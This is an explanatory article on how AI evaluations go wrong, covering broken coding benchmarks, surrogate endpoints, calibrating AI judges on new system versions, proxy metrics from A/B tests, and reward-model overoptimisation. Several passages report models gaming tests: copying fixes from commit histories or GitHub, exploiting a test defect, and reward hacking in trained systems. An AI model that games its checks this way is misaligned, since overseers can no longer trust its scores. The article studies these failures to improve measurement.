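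The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample, which consisted of problems that models often fail. Tests that reject correct answers make models fail, so the sample will contain an unusually large share of such tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, since the audit did not cover those problems. Even 16.4% is well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

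An answer that a flawed test rejects may also be wrong for other reasons, so the fail is not always false. A flawed test can also produce a pass that is hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of some original fixes. On such problems, a model may pass only because it saw the project's later code in training.

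OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter that read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken. In the second, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

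Unlike the 59.4%, this is an estimate for all the public tasks, but both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so it misses any broken ones among the other 445. The engineers formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis, which is better than asking them to approve a verdict. But the account doesn't mention mixing in unflagged tasks for comparison, so readers can't tell how often the same engineers would have called an ordinary task broken. Mohammadi's subtraction accounts for that rate.

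OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests were too strict, its description was vague or misleading, or its tests checked too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this last problem as the main one for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher chose it for 4.1%. Models can pass broken tasks. If a model passes 80.3% of tasks and at least 27.4% are broken, then at least 7.7% of tasks are both broken and passed. Copying may explain some models' passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

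OpenAI conducted both audits, and it has an interest in finding unfair tests because its models lose points to them. Some of the evidence went against that interest, since it showed that OpenAI's model had seen solutions in training and that the replacement OpenAI had recommended was flawed. The Pylint and SymPy examples are public, so anyone can check them. The percentages depend on judgements about how much a description may leave a programmer to infer, and the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks.

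Unfair grading also occurs in other benchmarks. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, the score rose to 95%, though part of the increase may have come from a less restrictive setup that Anthropic also introduced.

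### Tests that accept unfinished code

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR looked for the opposite error, code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

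| Problem | Among 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 | 2 |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but passing and failing attempts had similar results in the other four rows. Only four attempts passed, so the exact proportions aren't very reliable. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair each, but this is a rough guess by people who didn't maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and a small company might have accepted some of the code.

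The researchers also checked how the agent had passed. In several runs it had found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. If the researchers had looked only at pass marks, they would have counted these runs as successes.

The follow-up was the maintainer study described earlier, METR (2026). It covered 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, test scores were still 24 points higher than merge rates on average (standard error 2.7). The gap appeared in all three projects. METR also found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included, and METR considers the evidence weak.

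An error this large also distorts any figure calculated from the scores. METR often describes a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude 4 Opus by the tests (39 minutes to 35) but behind it by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). These estimates are uncertain because most of the tasks are of similar length, but METR did find GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A test suite that ignores code quality can therefore rank models differently than maintainers would.

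The study gave the models only one attempt. It also put the maintainers in artificial conditions, where the issues were old and they couldn't run their usual automated checks.

Programs can also help find false passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduces PatchDiff, which generates tests on which a model's fix and the human fix behave differently. The issue may allow both behaviours, so someone still has to decide whether the model's fix is wrong.

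### Reading both passes and failures

OpenAI's first audit and METR's maintainer study examined the same benchmark and found opposite faults, largely because they covered different answers. OpenAI started from problems that a model often failed, where tests that reject good code show up. Tests that accept bad code would mostly be among the problems the model solved, which the audit left out. METR's maintainers read code that had passed. In a side check, they also read 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. METR didn't choose the 31 changes at random, so they are weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

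The same would happen at the invented company if the team read only the answers that its judge failed. It would find all 14 false fails and none of the 48 false passes, and the reverse if it read only the passes. Failures attract more attention because they look like problems, but the judge is wrong about roughly the same share of each group, 16% of the failures and 15% of the passes.

It is as important to read the transcripts after a good result as after a bad one. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large improvement in a new model but read the transcripts first. The new model tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. When he fixed the defect, most of the improvement disappeared. This is a single anecdote on a vendor's blog,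 but someone who read only the old model's failures would have had little reason to check the new model's queries.

All of these audits came late. SWE-bench Verified had been out for 18 months when OpenAI published its findings, and developers had been quoting its scores in their model releases. OpenAI had also used it to track risks under its safety framework. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro for about five months before the second audit. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified remained even though three engineers had checked every problem before its release.

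One likely reason is that people don't notice a test is too strict until somebody writes a correct solution that fails it. Anthropic advises test builders to prepare a reference solution for each task, to prove the task is solvable. This is useful, but it would not have exposed the problem with the Pylint test, because the developers wrote the test and the original fix together, and that fix passes. Only a second solution, by someone who hadn't seen the first, would have exposed it. Before the invented company relies on its judge, it can run this kind of check with little effort by having two staff members each write correct answers to the same 20 questions without consulting one another. The judge should pass all 40 answers.

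## Testing whether the proxy holds for a changed system

The invented support company has measured its judge's errors, corrected the score and logged the failures, but all the evidence comes from version A, the assistant that customers use now. The decision is about version B, which the engineers believe is better. If B's bad answers look different from A's, the judge may catch more or fewer of them, and labels on A's answers can't show which. Medical researchers worked on this problem first, because they often assess a new drug by a quick measurement instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer.

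### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call such a measurement a *surrogate endpoint*. For example, irregular heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, so doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular beats. Between 1986 and 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested such drugs on more than 1,700 patients. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but raised mortality.

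*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which an intervention raises a proxy that correlates with the goal, yet the goal falls. This can happen because the correlation describes how patients differ from one another, not what a drug does to them. For instance, irregular beats may be a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them would not repair the damage.

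In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome (*Informed decision‐making*). *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions: the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, the outcome depends on the surrogate, and the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The fourth, which is the hardest to meet, requires that among patients with the same surrogate value, those who took the drug do no better or worse than those who did not. The arrhythmia drugs can't have met it, since more patients died even though the surrogate improved.

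*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial protocols, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". The criteria still make clear that a surrogate can be valid for one treatment and fail for the next. Likewise, a team can't validate an AI judge once and then trust it on every later version of the system it evaluates.

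Tyler VanderWeele later identified three ways the paradox can arise, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* covers. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, for example if version B added explanations that raise the judge's score but also quoted more old prices. Something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate only in cases where the surrogate makes no difference to the outcome, such as simple delivery questions that version A already solved.

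### A new version with a better score

The invented company has version B answer 10,000 customer questions. The judge passes 84% of the answers, compared with 78.5% for version A. Applying the correction formula with A's error rates gives B a success rate of 80%, ten points higher than A's 70%.

But B writes long answers to nearly everything, and 93% of its bad answers are long, compared with half of A's bad answers. The judge caught 37% of A's long bad answers and 83% of its short ones. If it catches B's at the same rates, its true-fail rate on B is 0.93 × 0.37 + 0.07 × 0.83, or about 40%. The true-pass rate is still 95%, so the corrected formula gives (0.84 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.35 = 68.6%, which makes B slightly worse than A.

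| Invented figures | Version A | Version B, with A's error rates | Version B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 78.5% | 84% | 84% |
| Judge's true-fail rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Good answers | 70% | 80% | 68.6% |
| Good answers among those the judge passes | 85% | 90% | 78% |

This is a small example of the surrogate paradox. The judge's verdicts correlate with the goal labels on both versions, yet B gets a higher score from the judge while solving a smaller share of the problems. The judge is no worse than before at assessing either long or short answers, but B produces many more of the kind it assesses badly. The last row shows that Prentice's fourth condition fails, because even among answers with the same verdict, those from B are less likely to be good.

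The team already knew that its judge was weak on long answers, so it could have used a separate error rate for each length, but that would still have been a guess. When the team padded short bad answers, the added length explained only about two thirds of the judge's trouble with long ones, so the judge might be wrong about B's long answers more or less often than about A's.

Staff therefore label 200 random answers from B and find that 137 are good, which gives an estimated success rate of 68.5%, with an interval of roughly 62% to 75%. The 80% figure lies outside this interval, so they can reject it. The judge marked only 25 of the 63 bad answers as bad, which explains why the old correction went wrong.

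The team has too few labels to show which version is better. The true difference is 1.4 points, and the team would need about 16,000 labels on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The judge's marks hardly help, since even the best-weighted form of prediction-powered inference narrows B's interval only to about 63–74%. But the team may not need to know which version is better, because it was considering B for an apparent ten-point gain that it now knows does not exist.

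### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan turn this kind of check into a standard procedure, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, for judges that give graded scores. It has five steps:

1. The team obtains goal labels for a small share of the current system's answers, typically 5% to 25%.
2. It fits a curve that converts a judge's score into an expected goal label. The method, *isotonic regression*, lets the curve rise or stay flat but never fall, and keeps the average prediction equal to the average label. An optional first stage combines the score with the answer's length, so that a long answer and a short one with the same score can get different predictions.
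3. Each new system answers the same prompts. The judge scores the answers, and the team converts the scores with the curve and averages them.
4. The team collects 50 to 200 goal labels on each new system and subtracts the curve's prediction from each label. The difference is the *residual*. If the mean residual is zero, the curve is still right on average. This check is the *transport test*.
5. If the mean residual is clearly not zero, the team fits a new curve with labels from that system, or refuses to state how good the system is.

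The third step needs fresh answers from the new system. Landesberg and Narayan also tried to assess new systems from the old system's answers alone, by giving more weight to those the new system would have been likely to write. This method ranked only 38% to 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. One reason was that the old system rarely wrote answers typical of the new one. The estimates of how likely a system was to write a given answer were also unreliable.

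The test of the full procedure used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that deliberately gave confusing, unhelpful answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people, and GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as the judge.

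| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems ranked correctly, on average | 91% | 94% |
| 95% intervals that contained the reference value | 0% | about 95% |

With all the prompts and 5% of them labelled, ranking accuracy reached 99%. The average gain in ranking was modest because the raw scores already ranked most pairs correctly. Five systems make only ten pairs, and four of those include the unhelpful system, which was much worse than the rest.

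The improvement in the intervals matters more, though the 95% figure leaves out the unhelpful system and depends on allowing for error in the curve. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the curve as exact, their intervals contained the reference value only 15% to 52% of the time. They reached about 95% by correcting for bias and refitting the curve on up to 2,000 resampled sets of labels.

Three of the new systems passed the transport test. The unhelpful system failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the curve rated it far too high. Landesberg and Narayan refuse to report a level for it but say that its ranking is still valid, because its corrected value of about 0.48 is well below the other systems' 0.75. But if 0.48 is the value after the correction, the value before it was 0.79, which would have ranked the worst system first. The high ranking accuracy suggests that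 this did not happen, but the published figures are not enough to be sure.

The benchmark used GPT-5's scores as the reference, so it shows that a team can estimate an expensive model's scores from a cheap model's. It does not show that either model agrees with people, because both may make the same mistake. Landesberg and Narayan let the team choose the reference and expect it to come from human raters or business results in practice.

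A smaller experiment on programming tasks used unit tests as the reference. GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on average, and the researchers advise against letting a model judge its own output without a transport test.

### What a passed test can miss

The invented judge gives only two scores, pass and fail, so its curve has two points. On version A, 85% of the passed answers and 16% of the failed ones were good. Applying these shares to B gives an estimate of 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.16, or about 74% good answers, which is five points above the true rate. But with 200 labels, the 95% interval around the mean residual runs from about −11 to +1 points. It includes zero, so B would pass the transport test.

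The team would need about 500 labels for an 80% chance of detecting an error of this size. With 50 labels, it could reliably detect only errors of about 17 points. The error for Landesberg and Narayan's unhelpful system was 31 points, so it was easy to detect. A passed test therefore means little without the interval. The team should collect more labels if the largest error in the interval would change its decision.

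A mean residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel out, as when the judge overrates billing answers and underrates delivery answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of judge scores, and in each user group where fairness matters. They also advise repeating the test over time, because the relation between score and goal can change.

The curve gave 74% for version B and the correction formula gave 80% because they make different assumptions. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, while the curve assumes that answers with a given score are as likely to be good as before. If B really solved 80% of problems and the judge's error rates had not changed, the formula would be right and the curve would still give 74%.

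Landesberg and Narayan demonstrated this weakness of their own method on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. In the test data, the first answer was better about 51% of the time. When they changed that share in the calibration data to 30% or 70%, the curve's estimates were off by 14 points in one direction or the other, while the formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. When the two sets of data matched, the curve was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for the formula. The formula is safer if the new system may simply be better or worse, while the curve is more efficient if the labelled answers resemble the new ones. Neither assumption holds for version B, but this is visible only in the fresh labels.

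### Checking a metric against past A/B tests

For user metrics, the goal label may take months to arrive. Suppose the invented company's goal is for customers to renew their subscriptions, but it wants to choose between versions by the thumbs-up rate in the first two weeks. It runs an *A/B test*, giving each version to a randomly chosen group of customers and comparing what they do. It can quickly see which version gets more thumbs-ups, but it needs some reason to think that version will also get more renewals.

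Customers who click thumbs-up tend to renew, but this doesn't show that a change that raises thumbs-up will also raise renewals, because loyal customers may do both. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Users who click more may also buy more, but a clickbait headline can raise clicks and lower purchases.

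Past A/B tests provide more direct evidence. For each test, the company records the effect on thumbs-ups and the later effect on renewals. If changes that raised thumbs-ups usually raised renewals too, the two effects will correlate across tests.

This correlation is misleading until the company deals with shared noise. By chance, one test may put slightly more loyal customers in the group that gets the new version. Thumbs-ups and renewals will then both look higher in that group, even if the new version did nothing. Over many tests, such accidents produce a correlation of their own. For tests with n customers each, split equally between two versions, Bibaut and colleagues show that on average

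**observed covariance of the effects = covariance of the true effects + (4/n) × covariance of the two metrics across customers**

The last term shrinks in larger tests, but it can still dominate because the effects that companies look for are often tiny. In a simulation from *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. This noise raises the expected correlation between the measured effects to 0.53. The simulated values are deliberately exaggerated, but in Google's tests the noise in many short-term metrics had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

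Companies with data on millions of users can estimate the noise term precisely, and Bibaut and colleagues subtract it. They tried this on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut the tests down to one million users each, the apparent relation between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise removed about 63% of the bias. However, they measured that bias against an estimate from the same method applied to the full data.

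### Choosing among metrics

A metric also has to be steady enough for an ordinary test to detect a change in it. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine both requirements in one number:

**proxy quality = correlation of the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the true effects on the proxy)**

The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose one metric has a true correlation of 0.8 with renewals but three times as much noise as real variation. Its quality is 0.8 / √(1 + 3) = 0.40. A second metric with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.2 has a quality of 0.5 / √(1 + 0.2) = 0.46, so it is the better choice. In a test ten times as large, both noise ratios fall to a tenth, and the first metric becomes the better choice, with a quality of 0.70 compared with 0.50.

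Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three short-term metrics. They used a statistical model of all the tests to separate true effects from noise, chose weights for the metrics on some of the tests and checked the weighted proxy on the others. They scored each proxy by how often it and the long-term outcome moved significantly in the same direction, minus how often they moved in opposite directions. The weighted proxy scored 0.67, the best single metric and an earlier weighting method both scored 0.61, and the metric that reacted to the most tests scored 0.22. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a similar process at Netflix, which compared a new proxy with its old one on 123 past tests, adopted the new one and has since computed it for 257 tests.

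More recently, Provenzano (2026) questioned whether a company should always remove the shared noise. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, he studied 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies at the retailer Zalando. He argues that subtracting the noise improves the estimate for each proxy but can make it harder to tell which proxy is best. In his example, two proxies have true covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the long-term outcome, and shared noise adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The observed values, 2.0 and 1.2, are in the right order and 0.8 apart. Subtracting the noise reduces the gap to 0.2 but leaves the random error from having a limited number of experiments as large as before, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies equally reliably.

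In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ranked 82% of proxy pairs correctly. Methods that removed all of the shared noise ranked between 64% and 73% correctly, and one that corrected only for noise in the proxy itself ranked 85% correctly. The differences on held-out real experiments were mostly in the same direction, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The result depends on the fact that, in Zalando's data, the proxies with the most shared noise also tended to be the best. With clickbait, they would tend to be the worst, and leaving the noise in would favour the wrong metric. A company can find out which case it is in by randomly splitting the customers of each past experiment into two halves, then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the long-term outcome in the other. No customer is in both halves, so the two measurements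 share no noise.

### The surrogate index

These methods need many past experiments. The *surrogate index*, developed by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, can use the histories of individual users instead. The company fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, applies it to everyone in a new A/B test, and compares the average predictions for the two groups. Causal Judge Evaluation applies this idea with the judge's score in place of the short-term outcomes.

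The index is valid only if the change affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term outcomes taken together (Prentice's fourth condition), and if the relation the model learned still holds in the new test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, many of whom doubted these assumptions. For example, people with more free time use a service more both now and later, so their histories exaggerate how much extra use today increases future use. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on such histories gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

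A biased index can still lead to good decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days with measured effects over 63 days, for 1,098 test groups in 200 Netflix A/B tests. Their simple index, which predicts a metric from its own early values, led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day measurement about 95% of the time. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days and none were significantly harmful. The index favoured 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit.

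The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant and a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed that often. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's report that the index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, since the gap between 86.5% and 79% would limit agreement to 92.5%. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days of the same users' behaviour, so the prediction and the outcome share some of their noise.

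### Changes without a precedent

Most experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop did not think effects commonly change sign between the short and the long run. The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including pricing and changes to content quality. In two cases, at Facebook and YouTube, relying on the early figures would have led to the wrong choice. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

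The workshop dealt mainly with recommendation and search, but Sigerson and colleagues suggest a similar problem may arise when developers change a chatbot's model or instructions. For the invented company, the switch from short answers to long ones is a change in content, so customers' first reactions to version B may predict renewals poorly.

A large archive of past tests might not help. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that effects in a new test come from the same distribution as those in the old ones, and they warn that their method may not work well when conditions change a lot. If the company's past tests were mostly about page layout and reminder emails, they contain little evidence about a new way of answering questions. The company would have to keep some randomly chosen customers on version A and compare renewals directly. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing replaces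 a well-run long-term experiment.

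## Testing what happens when the proxy is optimised

The transport test checks an evaluator on a new system's ordinary answers, but a team can also use the evaluator to select answers. Suppose the invented support company wants its assistant to write several drafts for each question and send the customer the one the judge scores highest. The judge's error rate on ordinary drafts is then a poor guide to its error rate on the drafts customers receive, because its errors affect which drafts are sent.

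### Why winners carry the evaluator's errors

For this use, the judge has to give a graded score, such as its probability that an answer solves the problem. Each score can be treated as the draft's true quality plus an error. If quality and error vary equally and independently, and the errors average zero, the highest-scoring of 64 drafts will score about 3.3 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Half of that lead will come from quality and half from error. The customer still gets a much better draft than usual, but the score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two even though the judge has no bias on ordinary drafts, an effect known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

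A flaw that reliably earns a high score is worse. Suppose one draft in 100 has a feature that earns the judge's top score even though the draft solves nothing. An audit of 400 ordinary drafts would find about four of these, which the team might reasonably log as a minor failure. But the chance that at least one of n drafts has the feature is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for four drafts, 15% for 16 and 47% for 64. With 64 drafts per question, nearly half of the customers would get a useless answer.

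### Selection, revision and training

Choosing among samples is the mildest kind of optimisation pressure. The assistant doesn't change, every chosen answer is one it could have written anyway, and the number of samples limits how unusual that answer can be.

In repeated revision, engineers change the assistant's instructions, score the result, keep the change if the score rises and start the next revision from there. Each comparison averages over many conversations, so luck mostly cancels out, but a steady bias in the judge does not. After 20 rounds, the assistant may write in a way that the original rarely did. The invented version B could have started giving long answers this way without anyone wanting them.

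Software can now run this loop without people. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes systems that search for better algorithms by maximising a single score, and others that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. It calls the evaluator "the component most exposed to gaming" and treats it as part of the system's design, because a reported gain depends on how closely the score follows true quality.

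Training applies the most optimisation pressure, because each step changes the model and the next step builds on that change. It can therefore produce outputs that the original model would almost never have written. OpenAI applied this kind of pressure when it used thumbs-up signals to train GPT-4o.

### The best-of-n test

A team can measure the effect of selection before it deploys anything:

1. The assistant writes 64 answers to each of a sample of questions that nobody used to build the judge.
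2. The judge scores them all. For each question, the team finds the top scorer among the first answer alone, the first four, the first 16 and all 64.
3. Staff grade these winners in mixed order, without seeing the scores or knowing how many answers each one beat.
4. The team plots the average judge score and the average staff grade against the number of answers, n.

The same answer often wins at more than one level, so each question needs 3.25 grades on average rather than four, or about 650 grades for 200 questions. The result for n = 1 repeats the ordinary audit.

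Researchers usually plot such results against the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones. For best-of-n selection, it is

**KL = log n − (n − 1)/n**

with the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the winner's rank. Number the possible answers to a question from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the winner of n draws falls at point u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, provided no scores tie. It grows slowly, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 3.17 at n = 64.

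Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study on which most later work builds. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the people. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they optimised answers for a proxy and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

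- best-of-n: **goal gain = d(α − βd)**
- reinforcement learning: **goal gain = d(α − β log d)**

Here α sets how fast the goal improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and did not derive them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

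Suppose the invented company's results follow the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4, so the goal gain is d(1 − 0.4d). The gains below are in standard deviations of ordinary answers, and the judge's scores are normally distributed.

| Drafts (n) | KL | d | Gain in judge's score | Gain in staff grade | Staff gain as share of judge's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 53% |
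| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 0.62 | 35% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 0.51 | 22% |

The judge's score keeps rising, while the staff grade peaks at about 12 drafts and then declines. If the curve continued, the draft the judge picked from about 1,400 would be no better than one picked at random. Luck alone can't explain the falling share in the last column. If the judge's errors were normally distributed and independent, the staff gain would stay a fixed share of the judge's gain. The falling share therefore means that the judge's errors are different among its highest scores.

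The company would do well to stop at four drafts, which provide 87% of the largest gain on the curve. Its 200 questions are too few to establish that 64 drafts are worse than 16, since the standard error of that difference is about 0.09 and the interval for the change runs from −0.28 to +0.06. The company can conclude that the extra 48 drafts bring little or no benefit, but it would need about 1,000 questions to show that they do harm.

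### What the largest errors decide

Whether the curve eventually turns down depends on how good the answers with the very highest scores are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average goal value of answers at rank u and express the value of the winner as

**value at n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du**

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1, and an additional draw affects quality mainly through the ranks near 1 − 1/n. More draws can therefore reduce quality only if Q decreases somewhere, and the closer to the top the decrease begins, the more draws it takes for the loss to appear. Applying a strictly increasing calibration curve to the judge's scores cannot help, because their ranking, and so the selected draft, stays the same.

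Gui and colleagues then work out what happens with ever more draws when quality has an upper limit.

| Errors in the score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for every answer | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace, where large errors are more common | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, where extreme errors are more common still | Returns to the average |
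| Normal, but with the widest spread on bad answers | Can fall below the average |

When errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score is more likely to come from a good answer with a large error than from a bad answer with an even larger one. When errors are heavy-tailed, the even larger error is hardly any rarer, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. The last row matters for the invented judge, which misjudges 40% of bad answers but only 5% of good ones. If its graded scores are also more erratic on bad answers, heavy selection could do worse than choosing at random, even with light-tailed errors.

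Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation of the proxy by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty is not enough when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in actual quality. It only has to produce an extreme-scoring output occasionally, and because such outputs were not very rare before training, making them slightly more common adds little KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty increases quality without limit.

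Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, one of them Starling 7B, were consistent with light tails. That is reassuring only if errors are also independent of quality, which they doubt because Gao and colleagues saw performance on the real goal fall. In their counterexample, a judge is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on middling ones. Those errors average zero, so the judge is right on average at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the quality of the top-scoring answers tends to the average. Given the normal distributions in their example, it should instead tend to the top of the middling range, one standard deviation higher, but in either case the judge fails to select the excellent answers.

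### How little a correlation guarantees

Teams often defend a proxy by its correlation with the goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take this as their definition of a reasonable proxy: it correlates with the goal on the behaviour of some existing "base" system. They say that *reward hacking* occurs if a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base system. They then prove a lower bound on the goal gain, with both gains in standard deviations and r as the correlation:

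**goal gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]**

The χ² divergence also measures distance from the base system's behaviour, but it grows much faster than KL when the optimised system favours outputs that the base system rarely produced. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 1.3 at n = 4 and 31 at n = 64. If the judge's scores have the same normal distribution on every question, the bound rules out a loss at n = 4 when r is at least 0.42. The minimum r rises to 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.91 at n = 64. The invented judge's pass-or-fail marks correlate with the staff labels at about 0.62. If its graded scores had the same correlation, the bound would guarantee some improvement from choosing among four drafts, but would not guarantee any from choosing among 16.

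The bound describes the worst case, and the invented curve is much better than that at 16 drafts. But Laidlaw and colleagues also found large losses in practice. They trained systems on flawed proxies in four simulated tasks and one language-model task. In all five, the proxy correlated with the goal on the base system's behaviour, but unrestrained training on the proxy lowered performance on the goal. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, self-driving cars learned to keep other vehicles off the motorway. Speeds rose there, but the goal measure, based on total commuting time, became about 25 times worse.

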